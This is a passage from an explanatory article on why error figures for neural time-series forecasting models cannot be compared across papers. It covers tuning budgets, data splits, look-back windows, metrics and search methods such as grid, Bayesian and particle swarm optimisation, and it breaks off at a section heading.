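# Why error figures for neural forecasting models cannot be compared across papers when tuning and datasets differ

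## What does a published forecasting error depend on besides the model?

Time-series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity's future values from its past ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from last week's. Researchers who propose a new neural network for this task usually support it by comparing its average error on unseen data with the errors of older models. Many of those older errors come from other papers, so whether they can be compared depends on how each team produced its figures.

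### From a meter reading to an error figure

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Individual Household Electric Power Consumption* dataset holds 2,075,259 power readings from one house in Sceaux, near Paris, taken at one-minute intervals between December 2006 and November 2010. About 1.25% of the rows are missing. Averaging the readings over each hour gives a series of roughly 34,588 values.

A forecasting model is a function *f* that takes the last *L* values of such a series and returns a guess at the next *H*:

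(ŷ<sub>t+1</sub>, …, ŷ<sub>t+H</sub>) = *f*(x<sub>t−L+1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose a model takes one week of hourly data as input (the look-back window, *L* = 168) and predicts the next day (the horizon, *H* = 24). A researcher slides a 192-hour frame along the series one hour at a time and collects 34,397 training pairs of input and target. Neighbouring pairs share 191 of their 192 hours, so they provide much less information than 34,397 independent pairs would.

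A published error also depends on how the series is split. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026), a survey and code audit of small forecasting models, describes the usual convention of training on the first 70% of the series, validating on the next 10% and testing on the last 20% (some datasets use 60%, 20% and 20%). The split follows time order because a researcher who shuffled the hours first would train the model on Tuesday and Thursday and then test it on the Wednesday between them. Leakage is any route by which information from the test period reaches training or tuning, and some routes are less obvious than shuffling. For example, most teams rescale a series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they compute those two numbers over the whole series instead of the training part alone, information from the test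 period leaks into training.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, until its forecasts fit the training windows. Hyperparameters are settings that stay fixed during training. They include the number of layers, the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights) and often the look-back window. Tuning means training the model under several hyperparameter settings, scoring each on the validation part and keeping the best. The researcher should compute the test score, which the paper reports, only after tuning.

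The Sceaux house shows why the validation part exists. In *Building Energy Load Forecasting using Deep Neural Networks*, Marino, Amarasinghe and Manic (2016) trained LSTMs on its data. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a series step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. In their version, one LSTM reads the past and a second produces the forecast, here for the next 60 hours. They measured error as root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. With one layer of 5 units, the error was 0.713 on the training years and 0.640 on the test year. With 100 units, the training error was only 0.527, but the test error was 0.729, because the larger network had fitted the peculiarities of the training years. Marino and colleagues also report that the 100-unit network reached a test error of 0.634 at some point during training, which was better than the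 small network's final score. A researcher could not fairly have stopped training there, because only the test year shows where that point is. A validation part offers a stopping point without a look at the test year, but Marino and colleagues describe none. They used three years for training and the last for testing.

How thoroughly a team tunes depends on the search space and the tuning budget. The search space is the set of hyperparameter values the procedure may try, and the tuning budget is the number of settings the team trains and scores, or the computing time it uses to do so. In one experiment, Ait Yahia and colleagues tuned a plain linear model with a single hyperparameter, a penalty on large weights. They allowed six values, so six fits covered the whole space. A network with five hyperparameters and five candidate values for each has 3,125 combinations, and few teams train them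 all. A wider search does not guarantee a better test score. On a series of exchange rates, Ait Yahia and colleagues extended their range of penalties in both directions without changing the model or the data. A stronger penalty then scored best on the validation data, but the test error at the longest horizon rose from 0.916 to 1.10, because the validation years and the test years of that series behave differently.

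### What goes into the number

A reported error is therefore the joint outcome of at least six things:

error = *g*(model, tuning, data, data handling, metric, random seed)

The random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order in which the training windows arrive, so the same code gives slightly different results with different seeds. CycleNet is one of the models in the audit, and its developers release results for five seeds instead of one. Comparing two errors isolates the difference between the models only if the other five arguments of *g* are the same for both. For tuning, "the same" has to mean something like equal effort rather than identical hyperparameters, since a learning rate that suits one network may ruin another.

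A forecasting error depends on the dataset, even when the forecaster has no weights or hyperparameters. The seasonal naive forecast, which has neither, repeats the value from one period earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. Ait Yahia and colleagues ran it on several benchmark datasets under one protocol. For forecasts 96 hours ahead, its mean squared error (MSE) was 0.321 on Electricity, the hourly consumption of 321 clients, and 1.217 on Traffic, the hourly occupancy of roads at 862 sensors, with both datasets rescaled in the same way. The second error is nearly four times the first, and only the data differ. If the two figures had come from separate papers about different networks, a careless reader might have attributed the gap to the architecture.

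Differences in data handling are harder to spot, because two papers can name the same dataset and still treat it differently. If the test part of the Sceaux series is its last 20%, testing starts in February 2010 and leaves out December and January. If it is the last full year, as in Marino and colleagues, it includes a whole winter. The sampling interval also affects the error. Marino and colleagues report a test error of 0.667 for the next 60 minutes on the minute-by-minute data and 0.625 for the next 60 hours on the hourly data. These errors are measured on different series, because averaging over an hour removes the spikes from kettles and ovens, so the lower figure does not mean that two and a half days are easier to predict than one hour.

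A published error also depends on when researchers choose to start each forecast. Ait Yahia and colleagues describe a pipeline that moves the forecast window through the test period one step at a time. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark TIME for pretrained forecasters (models trained once on many series and then applied to new ones without further training), move the window by a whole horizon, so that no two test windows overlap. For one-day forecasts on the last 20% of the Sceaux series, the first rule gives about 6,900 forecasts and the second gives 288. Under the second rule, every forecast also starts at the same hour of the day. A model that does well on forecasts starting at midnight and badly on those starting at five in the afternoon would therefore get different but correct scores under the two rules.

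A published error also depends on the metric. Papers variously report squared, absolute or percentage errors, on the original scale or a rescaled one, and a model can rank ahead of another on one of these measures and behind it on a different one.

### Run together, copied or collected

Papers compare models in three ways, and they differ in how many of these things stay fixed.

The safest comparison runs all the models in one paper on the same set-up. The developers of PhaseFormer, a small network for periodic data, did this by running the official code of five rival models on seven datasets, with a look-back window of 720 steps for every model. Because the data, split and metric were the same, PhaseFormer's error of 0.386 on Traffic can be meaningfully compared with the 0.394 of PatchTST, a much larger network. Tuning remains the weak spot. PhaseFormer's developers report about 1,200 weights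 for the Traffic model, but Ait Yahia and colleagues counted about 38,700 or 276,000, depending on the horizon, from the released script for that dataset. They could not determine which version had produced the 0.386, and they treat this as a gap in reproducibility rather than an error.

Running every rival model takes time and computing power, so many authors run only their own and copy the baseline figures from earlier papers. This can work if the new experiment closely matches the old one. Marino and colleagues chose their data split to match an earlier study of the Sceaux house, and cautiously described their results as comparable to that study's. But copying also preserves mistakes. The developers of xPatch knew of a flaw in widely used test code, which silently discards the last incomplete batch of test windows. They kept the flaw in their default settings to match the published baselines,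 and they report results without it separately.

The third practice, cross-paper comparison in the strict sense, is to collect figures from separate papers and rank the models by them without rerunning anything. The models were tested under the same conditions only if the original authors happened to make the same choices. In the early years of deep learning for forecasting, they seldom did. Qiao and colleagues recall that a typical study then used four to six datasets, that the selection varied between studies, and that no common protocol existed. Shared benchmarks have since narrowed the choice of data, but Ait Yahia and colleagues still find that published comparisons mix architectures, optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) and tuning budgets.

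### Eleven energy studies and one house

In a 2023 article on energy forecasting in the journal *Energies*, Bacanin and colleagues summarise eleven earlier studies in a table of related work. The studies differ in their datasets, their metrics and how the hyperparameters were chosen. Some researchers tuned by hand. Others used grid search, which tries every combination on a list, or random search, which draws combinations by chance. Some used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to pick the next setting to try, or Optuna, a software library that automates such searches. Others used a metaheuristic, a general search procedure such as a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate settings over several rounds.

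The table works as a summary of the literature but would be close to meaningless as a ranking. A low error in one row might reflect a better network, a longer tuning search, a steadier load or a more lenient metric, and the rows don't contain the information needed to tell these apart.

Two of the eleven studies used data from the same house in Sceaux and built their models from similar components, but their published results do not show whether the later model improves on the earlier one. *Predicting residential energy consumption using CNN-LSTM neural networks* (Kim and Cho, 2019) places a convolutional network, which picks out local patterns across several variables, in front of an LSTM, and reports the lowest RMSE among the methods it compares. *A CNN-Sequence-to-Sequence network with attention for residential short-term load forecasting* (Aouad et al., 2022) combines a convolutional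 network with one network that processes past data, another that produces the forecast, and a mechanism that gives more weight to the most relevant past hours. It reports a 9.6% improvement in MSE over different horizons.

The table by Bacanin and colleagues does not support that reading, because its entries for the two studies differ in tuning method, forecast time scale and set of metrics. The headline figures also use different error scales. On any single test, a 9.6% cut in MSE is only about a 4.9% cut in RMSE.

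That gain can be compared with the effect of hyperparameters alone on the same house. In the experiments of Marino and colleagues, going from 5 units to 100 raised the final test MSE by about 30%, though a careful team would have rejected the larger network. A fairer comparison is between their best plain network and a version with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it memorises less. Adding dropout, along with a small change in the number of layers and units, lowered the MSE by nearly 5%, about half the improvement that Aouad and colleagues report. The forecasts in the two papers differ too much for an exact comparison, but ordinary adjustments to an existing network could produce a gain of this size. Such a gain is therefore good evidence for a new architecture only if the older models were tuned with similar care.

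Copied figures make the published results for this house even harder to compare. Kim and Cho appear to have taken one of their baseline figures from Marino and colleagues, who split the data differently. If so, Kim and Cho's results table mixes models tested on different periods, and later papers that copy from it will repeat the mismatch.

None of this shows how large the distortions usually are. The remaining questions are how far tuning alone can change an error or reverse a ranking, and how much the search method, the handling of a shared dataset, the metric and the choice of test data add. If these effects are as large as the gaps between models, it also matters whether anyone can correct published figures afterwards or whether a fair comparison requires a new, controlled run.

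## How much can tuning alone change a model's error and its rank?

If one team trains a model under a single setting, and another trains the same model under forty settings and reports only its best result, the second team will almost always report the lower error. If both teams pick their settings at random, the expected gap can be calculated with elementary probability.

### The best of n trials

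Call the training and scoring of one randomly chosen setting a trial. Let *F*(x) be the probability that a trial's error is x or less, and let *a* be the lower limit of the errors that the search space allows. The best of *n* independent trials is worse than x only if every one of them is worse than x, and the probability of that is (1 − *F*(x))<sup>n</sup>. Adding up these probabilities over all x above *a* gives the expected distance between the best trial and the limit, so

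E[best of *n* trials] = *a* + ∫<sub>a</sub><sup>∞</sup> (1 − *F*(x))<sup>n</sup> dx

More trials shrink the integral and leave *a* unchanged, so a larger tuning budget lowers the expected error of any model whose error varies with its settings, without changing the model.

In an invented case, trial errors are spread evenly between 0.16 and 0.20, so the integral is 0.04/(*n* + 1). If two teams tune the same model, one that runs a single trial can expect an error of 0.180, and one that runs forty can expect about 0.161, which is over 10% lower.

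How quickly the error improves depends on how common good settings are. If the range stays at 0.16 to 0.20 but *F*(x) = ((x − 0.16)/0.04)³, only one trial in a thousand lands in the best tenth of the range, instead of one in ten.

| Trials | Expected best error, good settings common | Expected best error, good settings rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| 8 | 0.164 | 0.177 |
| 20 | 0.162 | 0.173 |
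| 40 | 0.161 | 0.170 |

Suppose the two columns belong to two different models. Both can reach an error of 0.16, but after forty trials each, one still looks about 6% worse than the other. Giving every model the same number of trials is fairer than giving one model forty and the rest one, but it still favours models that are easy to tune.

The formula assumes independent trials, so a search that learns from its earlier results follows a different curve. It also describes the validation error, which the team uses to choose a model. Part of a low validation error is luck, so the test error usually improves by less. On the exchange-rate series that Ait Yahia and colleagues used, a wider search even made the test error worse.

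### When the budget decides the ranking

If two models' errors vary by different amounts across tuning trials, the number of trials can determine which model ranks first. Suppose model A's errors are spread evenly between 0.170 and 0.180, and model B's between 0.160 and 0.220. Their expected best errors after *n* trials are 0.170 + 0.01/(*n* + 1) and 0.160 + 0.06/(*n* + 1), which are equal at four trials. Teams that honestly report their best results should therefore expect A to win if they run three trials of each model, and B to win if they run ten.

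In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues found such crossings in language processing and proposed that papers report the whole curve of expected best score against budget. Lucic and colleagues had approximated the same quantity in 2018 by resampling their results many times, and Dodge and colleagues replaced the resampling with a direct formula. Their formula is for accuracy, where the highest score is best, so it contains *F*<sup>n</sup> in place of (1 − *F*)<sup>n</sup>.

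One experiment compared a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) with a convolutional network on a task with five classes of sentiment, using 50 random trials of each. The logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy below about ten trials, and the network had the higher accuracy above that. Another experiment revisited a published recommendation to keep pretrained word representations fixed instead of training them further on the new task. The recommendation held for computing budgets between about six hours and one day. Further training gave the better result with ten days, and an older kind of word representation that needs less computing did better with less than two hours.

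Estimating the curve reliably takes many trials. Dodge and colleagues use the observed distribution of scores in place of the true one, which is equivalent to drawing *n* results with replacement from the team's own list. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the best score look worse on average than it should, because the same mediocre result can be drawn several times. Averaging the best score over all subsets of *n* different results removes the bias. In simulations built from real document-classification results, with 25 trials per model, the biased estimate ranked the wrong network higher at budgets of 20 to 25 trials. With 50 trials and a budget of 20, nominal 95% confidence intervals from resampling contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

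Later work estimates the uncertainty in these curves more reliably. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives confidence bands that hold for any distribution of scores, but they soon become wide. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) tested bands of this kind built from 48 trials and found that they gave no information about budgets beyond eight trials. The paper obtains much tighter bands by assuming that the score near the best setting follows a simple curved surface plus noise. A forecasting team with twenty trials per model can therefore draw some conclusions about a budget of three or four trials, but its figure for the best of twenty is close to a single draw.

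### The same model, tuned and untuned

DLinear is a useful test case because it has little to tune. It splits each series into a smooth trend and a remainder, and forecasts each with one linear layer. In *There Are No Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) collected DLinear's published errors for 96-step forecasts on Weather, a widely used dataset of 21 meteorological variables recorded every ten minutes. They added two results of their own.

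DLinear's MSE was between 0.195 and 0.198 when all the models in a comparison shared the same settings. When researchers tuned it, the MSE was 0.176 in three earlier papers and 0.168 in new runs by Brigato and colleagues. Tuning therefore lowered the error by about 10% in the earlier papers and by 15% in the new runs. Some of the older figures were probably copied from one another, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

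Random variation between runs cannot explain a difference this large. For DLinear on Weather, averaged over four horizons, the mean of three seeds and the best of the three differ by 0.0001. The tuned figure is also probably close to the limit *a* for this model. Brigato and colleagues gave every model 40 trials over four look-back windows, four learning rates and several network widths and depths. DLinear has no hidden layers, so only the sixteen combinations of look-back and learning rate could affect it, and 40 trials can cover most of those. On the same test, Ait Yahia and colleagues also got 0.168 with a plain linear map, using a look-back of 720 steps and solving for the weights directly instead of training them gradually.

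Tuning can reorder a ranking as well as shift one model's error. The developers of TSLib, a widely used library of forecasting models, published two versions of their comparison. In one, every model used the same settings. In the other, they searched for settings separately for each model. Brigato and colleagues give the average MSE over TSLib's datasets for the top three models, which were the same in both versions:

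| Model | Shared settings | Separate search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 | 7.3% |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 | 15.6% |
| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 | 18.2% |

PatchTST and iTransformer are both transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to weigh most heavily. PatchTST compares stretches of time within one variable, while iTransformer compares variables with one another. N-BEATS is an older design that uses only fully connected layers. With shared settings, iTransformer ranks first, N-BEATS second and PatchTST third, but the order reverses when settings are tuned separately for each model.

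The search also changed the errors by more than the models differ from one another. After the search, the first and third models are 0.012 apart, while even iTransformer, which improved least, had its error fall by 0.025. Although both columns accurately report what the TSLib team ran, a new model with a tuned error of 0.320 would beat all three models if its developers took their baselines from the shared-settings column and lose to all three if they used the post-search column.

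The cause of the reversal is less clear. According to Brigato and colleagues, the TSLib publication does not give the search procedure, the parameter values or the look-back windows. PatchTST may have needed a longer look-back, a different learning rate or a smaller network, and each explanation would have different implications for someone choosing a model.

### Baselines that received less effort

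Uneven tuning is a bigger problem when it consistently favors the new model. Researchers know their own model well, have usually adjusted it for months, and have a stronger motive to improve its error figure than a rival's. If they then run the rivals at default settings, they are comparing a model that had *n* trials with models that had one each.

The developers of TimeMixer, a 2024 network that mixes several time scales, were unusually careful and reported results both ways. With shared settings, their model had the lowest MSE in 93.8% of the test cases. With a search for every model, the share fell to 81.2%, and in most of the remaining cases TimeMixer came second to PatchTST. It was still the clear winner in its own paper. When Brigato and colleagues ran a search of their own, modelled on the one for TimeMixer, they found TimeMixer, iTransformer and PatchTST performing about equally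 well. (Their wider re-evaluation, which *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026) extends to eight models, belongs with the question of which datasets decide a ranking.)

They also noticed that recent papers tend to leave out N-BEATS, although it came second in both TSLib rankings. Leaving out a baseline has the same effect as severely under-tuning it.

Readers often cannot tell how much tuning each model received. Dodge and colleagues used their curves to estimate how much random search would be needed to match published scores. In one case they concluded that the baselines had been tuned too little. In another they estimated about 18 days of computing on a graphics processor, which the original paper had not mentioned. Its authors probably tuned by hand, so the estimate measures how much computing someone else would need to match the result by random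 search, and may be far from the amount they used.

To study how tuning affects small networks, Madhusudhanan, Jawed and Schmidt-Thieme (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning MLP's for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, trained NLinear, a one-layer relative of DLinear, and several deeper variants on 20 datasets from the Monash Forecasting Repository, a public archive with its own table of results. They tried 1,620 settings with three seeds each, or 4,860 runs per dataset and 97,200 in all. They identified the learning rate, the look-back window and the size of the layer that produces the forecast distribution as important in explaining the differences in accuracy. The number and shape of the hidden layers, the usual focus of papers on new architectures, apparently mattered less.

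After choosing hyperparameters on the validation part, a team can either keep the trained model or train it again with the validation part included. Papers rarely report this choice. Madhusudhanan and colleagues measured its effect on the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast. On the weekly version of NN5, one of the archive's datasets, retraining raised the error from 0.875 to 1.143, or 31%. On a set of hourly series it lowered the error from 1.421 to 1.188, although results varied enough between seeds that some of this gain may be chance. On a set of yearly series the error rose from 4.2 to 35.6 because at least one retrained run failed badly. Across the 20 datasets, retraining lowered the error on 10, raised it on 9 and left one unchanged.

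The same study also shows that tuning has limits. The best tuned NLinear beat the classical statistical method TBATS, the strongest model overall in the archive's table, on 7 of the 20 datasets. It beat the best archived result of any model on 5. Each NLinear figure comes from thousands of runs, while the archived models used default look-back windows, so the comparison probably favours NLinear. It still lost on most of the datasets. A large search can make a mediocre model look competitive, but it cannot reduce the error below *a*.

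For simple models, *a* is often lower than published baselines suggest. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* examines benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard for pretrained forecasters. Studies of this kind usually include a seasonal naive forecast and DLinear as their simple baselines. In this paper, a carefully tuned ordinary linear regression beat many deep networks, including iTransformer, and also Chronos Base, a popular pretrained forecaster. The finding doesn't settle whether the best deep models would still win, but it does mean that beating DLinear at default settings is not enough to show that a model beats a carefully tuned linear regression.

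Training alone can produce the gap between a default and a tuned linear model. Ait Yahia and colleagues describe earlier work in which several popular linear forecasters proved mathematically equivalent to linear regression. In most of the tests, solving for the weights directly gave better forecasts than training them gradually. Both models can represent the same forecasts, so the difference comes from the fitting method.

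### The look-back window

Choosing a separate learning rate for each model is uncontroversial. Whether to choose a separate look-back window for each is less clear, because the window is a model setting that also determines how much data the model receives.

The argument for fixing the input window is that all models should forecast from the same information. If one network receives a month of history and another receives four days, the first may win because of the extra data rather than a better architecture. A short common window also keeps memory use manageable for every model. At 720 steps, Brigato and colleagues had to restrict TimeMixer to smaller networks than the other models, because larger versions of it needed more than 49 gigabytes on the graphics card. The 2023 paper that introduced TimesNet used 96 steps for all models in its comparison, for fairness, and many later papers have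 kept that number.

The main reply is that researchers already knew 96 steps was a bad choice for some of the models. DLinear's developers had reported that it learns too little from windows shorter than 336 steps. A comparison at 96 steps therefore puts DLinear at a disadvantage, and the tuned figures on the Weather dataset suggest how large it is.

Models with the same input window can still have different information. CycleNet stores a repeating cycle in its weights and receives each window's starting position in that cycle as an input. It can therefore use a weekly pattern even when the window covers four days, while a network that sees only the window cannot. The time covered by a window of 96 readings also varies by dataset, from four days of hourly readings to one day of 15-minute readings and only 16 hours of Weather, which is less than one daily cycle.

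Changing the look-back window can greatly change a single model's error. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the results that CycleNet's developers released for several look-backs and reproduced similar figures for SparseTSF, a very small linear model for periodic data. The MSEs below are averages over four horizons. ETTh1 contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer.

| Model and dataset | 96 steps | 192 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
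|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleNet, Traffic | 0.486 | – | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| CycleNet, Electricity | 0.170 | – | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| CycleNet, ETTh1 | 0.433 | – | 0.416 | 0.430 |
| SparseTSF, Traffic | 0.635 | 0.467 | 0.429 | 0.405 |
| SparseTSF, ETTh1 | 0.428 | 0.413 | 0.404 | 0.394 |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because the two models' developers used different versions of the test code. On Traffic, lengthening the window from 96 to 720 hourly steps lowers CycleNet's error by 0.080, or 16%. That is ten times the difference between PhaseFormer and PatchTST on the same dataset when both used 720 steps. SparseTSF's error falls by 36%, mostly between 96 and 192 steps, where the window first becomes longer than a week.

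But a longer window is not always better. On ETTh1, CycleNet does best at 336 steps and loses most of the gain at 720, while SparseTSF keeps improving. Replacing 96 with a larger standard value would therefore not solve the problem, because any single window would suit one model better than the other.

Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, argue that researchers should tune the lookback window separately for every model and task. They tested five window lengths between 96 and 720 steps. On the Weather dataset, forecasting 96 steps ahead, they retuned all the other hyperparameters for each length. The transformer Crossformer had a lower error than TimeMixer with a 96-step window but a higher error with a 336-step window, so two papers that each used only one of these lengths would rank the models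 in opposite order.

They also found that the best window length depends on whether a model treats each variable as a separate series or reads all the variables together. Models that treat variables separately did best at 96 steps in only 11% of cases, and usually did best at 336 or 720. Those that read all the variables together did best at 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases, so a standard window of 96 steps systematically favours them. Abdelmalak and colleagues suggest that a model using only one variable needs more of its history to make up for the missing information from the others, while long windows over many variables add noise.

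Their overall ranking, which puts PatchTST first, deserves less confidence than the look-back result. They ran 20 trials per model, dataset and horizon, in a search space with at least six hyperparameters and up to ten layers, so some models' errors may have stayed well above the lowest they could reach. They also copied a few figures from the TimeMixer paper, as cross-paper comparisons do. PatchTST has the lowest error on three of the seven standard datasets, but its figures for two of them, Electricity and Traffic, are copied. Their summary and detailed results also differ in places. For example, iTransformer's average error on Electricity is 0.220 in the summary, but the detailed figures average to 0.164.

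A single bad value can change a model's rank. Abdelmalak and colleagues report an error of 0.374 for DLinear on Weather at a horizon of 96, where other researchers report between 0.168 and 0.198. Their error for DLinear at the longer and presumably harder horizon of 192 is 0.210, so the 0.374 probably reflects a failed search or a mistake in the table. DLinear's average of 0.289 on Weather still includes it, and that average ranks the model ninth out of ten. If the value were 0.17, the average would be about 0.238 and DLinear would rank fourth.

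A fixed window is still useful for testing how well an architecture uses a given amount of data. If a new building has only a week of readings, for instance, all models should get that week. But to find out which model forecasts best for someone with years of data, each model should be allowed the window that suits it. Papers that fix the window at 96 usually run the first kind of test and present the result as if it came from the second. The worst arrangement is to tune the window for only some of the models. Abdelmalak and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that tried various windows for its own method and left the baselines at 96.

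### History length in pretrained forecasters

In most look-back experiments, researchers train a new network for each window, so the weights change along with the window. Pretrained forecasters allow a cleaner test because their weights stay fixed while an evaluator varies the length of the history. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, ran this test with four open models on GIFT-Eval. They ran each model with the history length from the leaderboard's reference code for that model, then with only the last 512 steps. The tests covered 70 combinations of dataset, sampling frequency and horizon in which the series were long enough for the cut to matter.

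| Model | History in the reference code (steps) | Change in error at 512 steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | up to 15,360 | +15.3% | +4.1% to +32.6% |
| Toto | up to 4,096 | +15.3% | +4.0% to +27.1% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4,000 | +6.2% | +1.6% to +10.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 2,048 | +2.7% | −0.9% to +6.2% |

For TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, the error rose in 64 of the 70 combinations, so a few unusual datasets cannot explain the direction of the effect. Its size is less certain, since leaving out one data source at a time gives estimates for TimesFM-2.5 from 6.7% to 17.7%. The estimates for both models exceed the 11.8% span in error among the top ten leaderboard entries on the same tests, but the intervals are too wide to establish that the true effects do. The error rose even more for two newer models, TimesFM-3 (31.8%) and Timestral-209M (28.9%), though on only twelve combinations.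 Sikder and Pillutla found no reliable effect for Chronos-Bolt.

An evaluator who gave all four models a common window of 512 steps, to treat them equally, would raise the error of TimesFM-2.5 by about 15% and that of Chronos-Bolt by perhaps 3%. If the two models had equal error at their intended history lengths, the choice of window would make them appear about 12% apart on the central estimates, even though both received the same data.

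A second unrecorded choice is how the evaluator turns a model's output into a forecast. Toto can produce many possible futures for each series. When Sikder and Pillutla took a single forecast from it, its error on the twelve combinations was 5.5% higher than the leaderboard's figure. When they drew 256 futures and used the median, as the reference code does, they reproduced the leaderboard's figure almost exactly. Both runs used the same model weights, and neither involved training or search.

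Even a stated history length can mislead, because it is only an upper limit. On a series of daily births in the United States, models with nominal histories of 2,048, 4,000 and 15,360 steps all received 983 steps, because no more data existed before the typical forecast date. In 13 of the 48 runs that Sikder and Pillutla checked, the model typically received less history than documented. GIFT-Eval and the other leaderboards they examined do not record the length a model actually received, so anyone repeating a published run has to work it out from the data and the code.

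## Does it matter whether the search was manual, Bayesian or metaheuristic?

The search procedure matters, but probably less than how many networks the team trains and which settings it allows, both of which tend to change along with the procedure. Load forecasting is a good field for checking this because researchers there often credit an improvement to the procedure itself. The systematic review *Hyperparameter Tuning of Load-Forecasting Models Using Metaheuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) found 165 papers from 2013 to 2023 that combine short-term load forecasting with a metaheuristic. A common claim is that an LSTM tuned by a particle swarm (a "PSO-LSTM") beats an ordinary LSTM.

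### One small problem, several searches

Suppose a team forecasts tomorrow's load with a one-layer LSTM and must choose a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.01 and a layer width between 8 and 512 units. Training is extremely sensitive to the learning rate, as Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) point out in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*. In this invented case, the validation error is lowest, at 0.160, with a learning rate of 0.004 and about 90 units, and it rises smoothly in every direction. The team doesn't know this and can find the error of a setting only by training a network with it.

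In a manual search, a researcher starts from values that worked before, such as a learning rate of 0.001 and 64 units, and gets an error of 0.164. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 gives 0.162, doubling the width makes no difference, and the researcher stops. The search took three training runs, but it also relied on what the researcher had learned from earlier projects about where to start. Papers seldom report the number of runs or this earlier experience.

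**Grid search.** The team lists three values for each hyperparameter and trains all nine combinations:

| Learning rate | 32 units | 128 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.192 |
| 0.001 | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.170 |
| 0.01 | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.168 |

The grid makes it easy to see that the learning rate matters more than the width, but it tests only three learning rates, however many networks the team trains at each. Adding a third hyperparameter with three values, such as the batch size, raises the number of combinations to 27, and adding two more with three values each raises it to 243.

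In random search, the team draws both values at random, with the learning rate spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Nine trainings now test nine learning rates. There is a 96% chance that at least one of them is within a factor of two of the best value, while none of the grid's three is. Bergstra and Bengio made this argument in 2012, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a larger example in which, with 60 trainings and six hyperparameters, a grid can test about two values of each and random search can test 60. Random search has no natural end, so the team has to set the budget itself.

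**Bayesian optimisation.** After a few random trials, the procedure fits a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the error of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition rule then picks the next setting to train. A common rule maximises the expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[max(0, *b* − *e*(x))]

where *b* is the lowest error so far and *e*(x) is the surrogate's uncertain prediction for setting x. Suppose *b* is 0.162. A setting with a predicted error of 0.163 and a standard deviation of 0.001 has an expected improvement of about 0.0001. One with a predicted error of 0.166 and a standard deviation of 0.006 has about 0.0009, so the rule tries it first, although its predicted error is higher.

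The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), available in the Optuna library, instead sorts the finished trials into a good group and a bad group, estimates how densely each group fills the search space, and picks a setting where the ratio of good density to bad density is high. If the learning rates of the good trials cluster between 0.002 and 0.008, the next one will probably fall there too. Levchenko, Rappos and colleagues (2024) say in *Chain-structured neural architecture search for financial time series forecasting* that this is equivalent to maximising expected improvement, and that TPE handles categorical choices, such as the optimizer, more easily than the usual surrogates do.

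**Early stopping of weak trials.** Successive halving starts training networks with many random settings and continues only the promising ones. A team might train 27 networks for 3 epochs (passes through the training data), take the best nine to 9 epochs, the best three to 27 and the last one to 81. That uses 243 epochs, the same as training three networks in full. It can drop a network with a low learning rate that starts slowly but would have ended up the best. Hyperband, a popular extension, reduces this risk by repeating the process with fewer networks and longer first rounds.

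A **genetic algorithm** keeps a population of, say, ten hyperparameter settings. In each round it favours those with low errors as parents, mixes their values and alters a few at random. One parent with a learning rate of 0.004 and 32 units (error 0.162) and another with 0.0005 and 128 units (error 0.168) might produce a child with 0.004 and 128 units, whose error is 0.160. Mixing works here because the two hyperparameters affect the error independently. If wide layers needed lower learning rates, the child could be worse than both parents.

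**Particle swarm optimisation (PSO).** Each setting is a particle with a position x and a velocity v. After each round, the procedure updates both:

v ← *w*v + *c*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub>(p − x) + *c*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>(g − x), then x ← x + v

Here p is the best position the particle has visited, g is the best position any particle has visited, and *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are random numbers between 0 and 1. The constants *w*, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> set the strength of momentum, of the pull towards p and of the pull towards g. For example, if a particle's learning rate has just moved from 10<sup>−2.8</sup>, its best so far, to 10<sup>−3</sup>, its velocity on the logarithmic scale is −0.2. If the swarm's best is 10<sup>−2.4</sup>, with *w* = 0.7, *c*<sub>1</sub> = *c*<sub>2</sub> = 1.5, *r*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4 and *r*<sub>2</sub> = 0.6, the new velocity is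 −0.14 + 0.12 + 0.54 = 0.52. The particle reverses direction and moves to 10<sup>−2.48</sup>, or about 0.0033. The same rule updates the width, which is rounded to a whole number of units.

In language-model-guided search, a recent variant, a language model proposes the next setting based on the earlier results and a description of the data. Saadallah, Andó and Orosz (2026) use this method to tune a bidirectional LSTM on weather data in *A Meta-Knowledge-Augmented LLM Framework for Hyperparameter Optimization in Time-Series Forecasting*.

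### What "PSO-LSTM beats LSTM" leaves open
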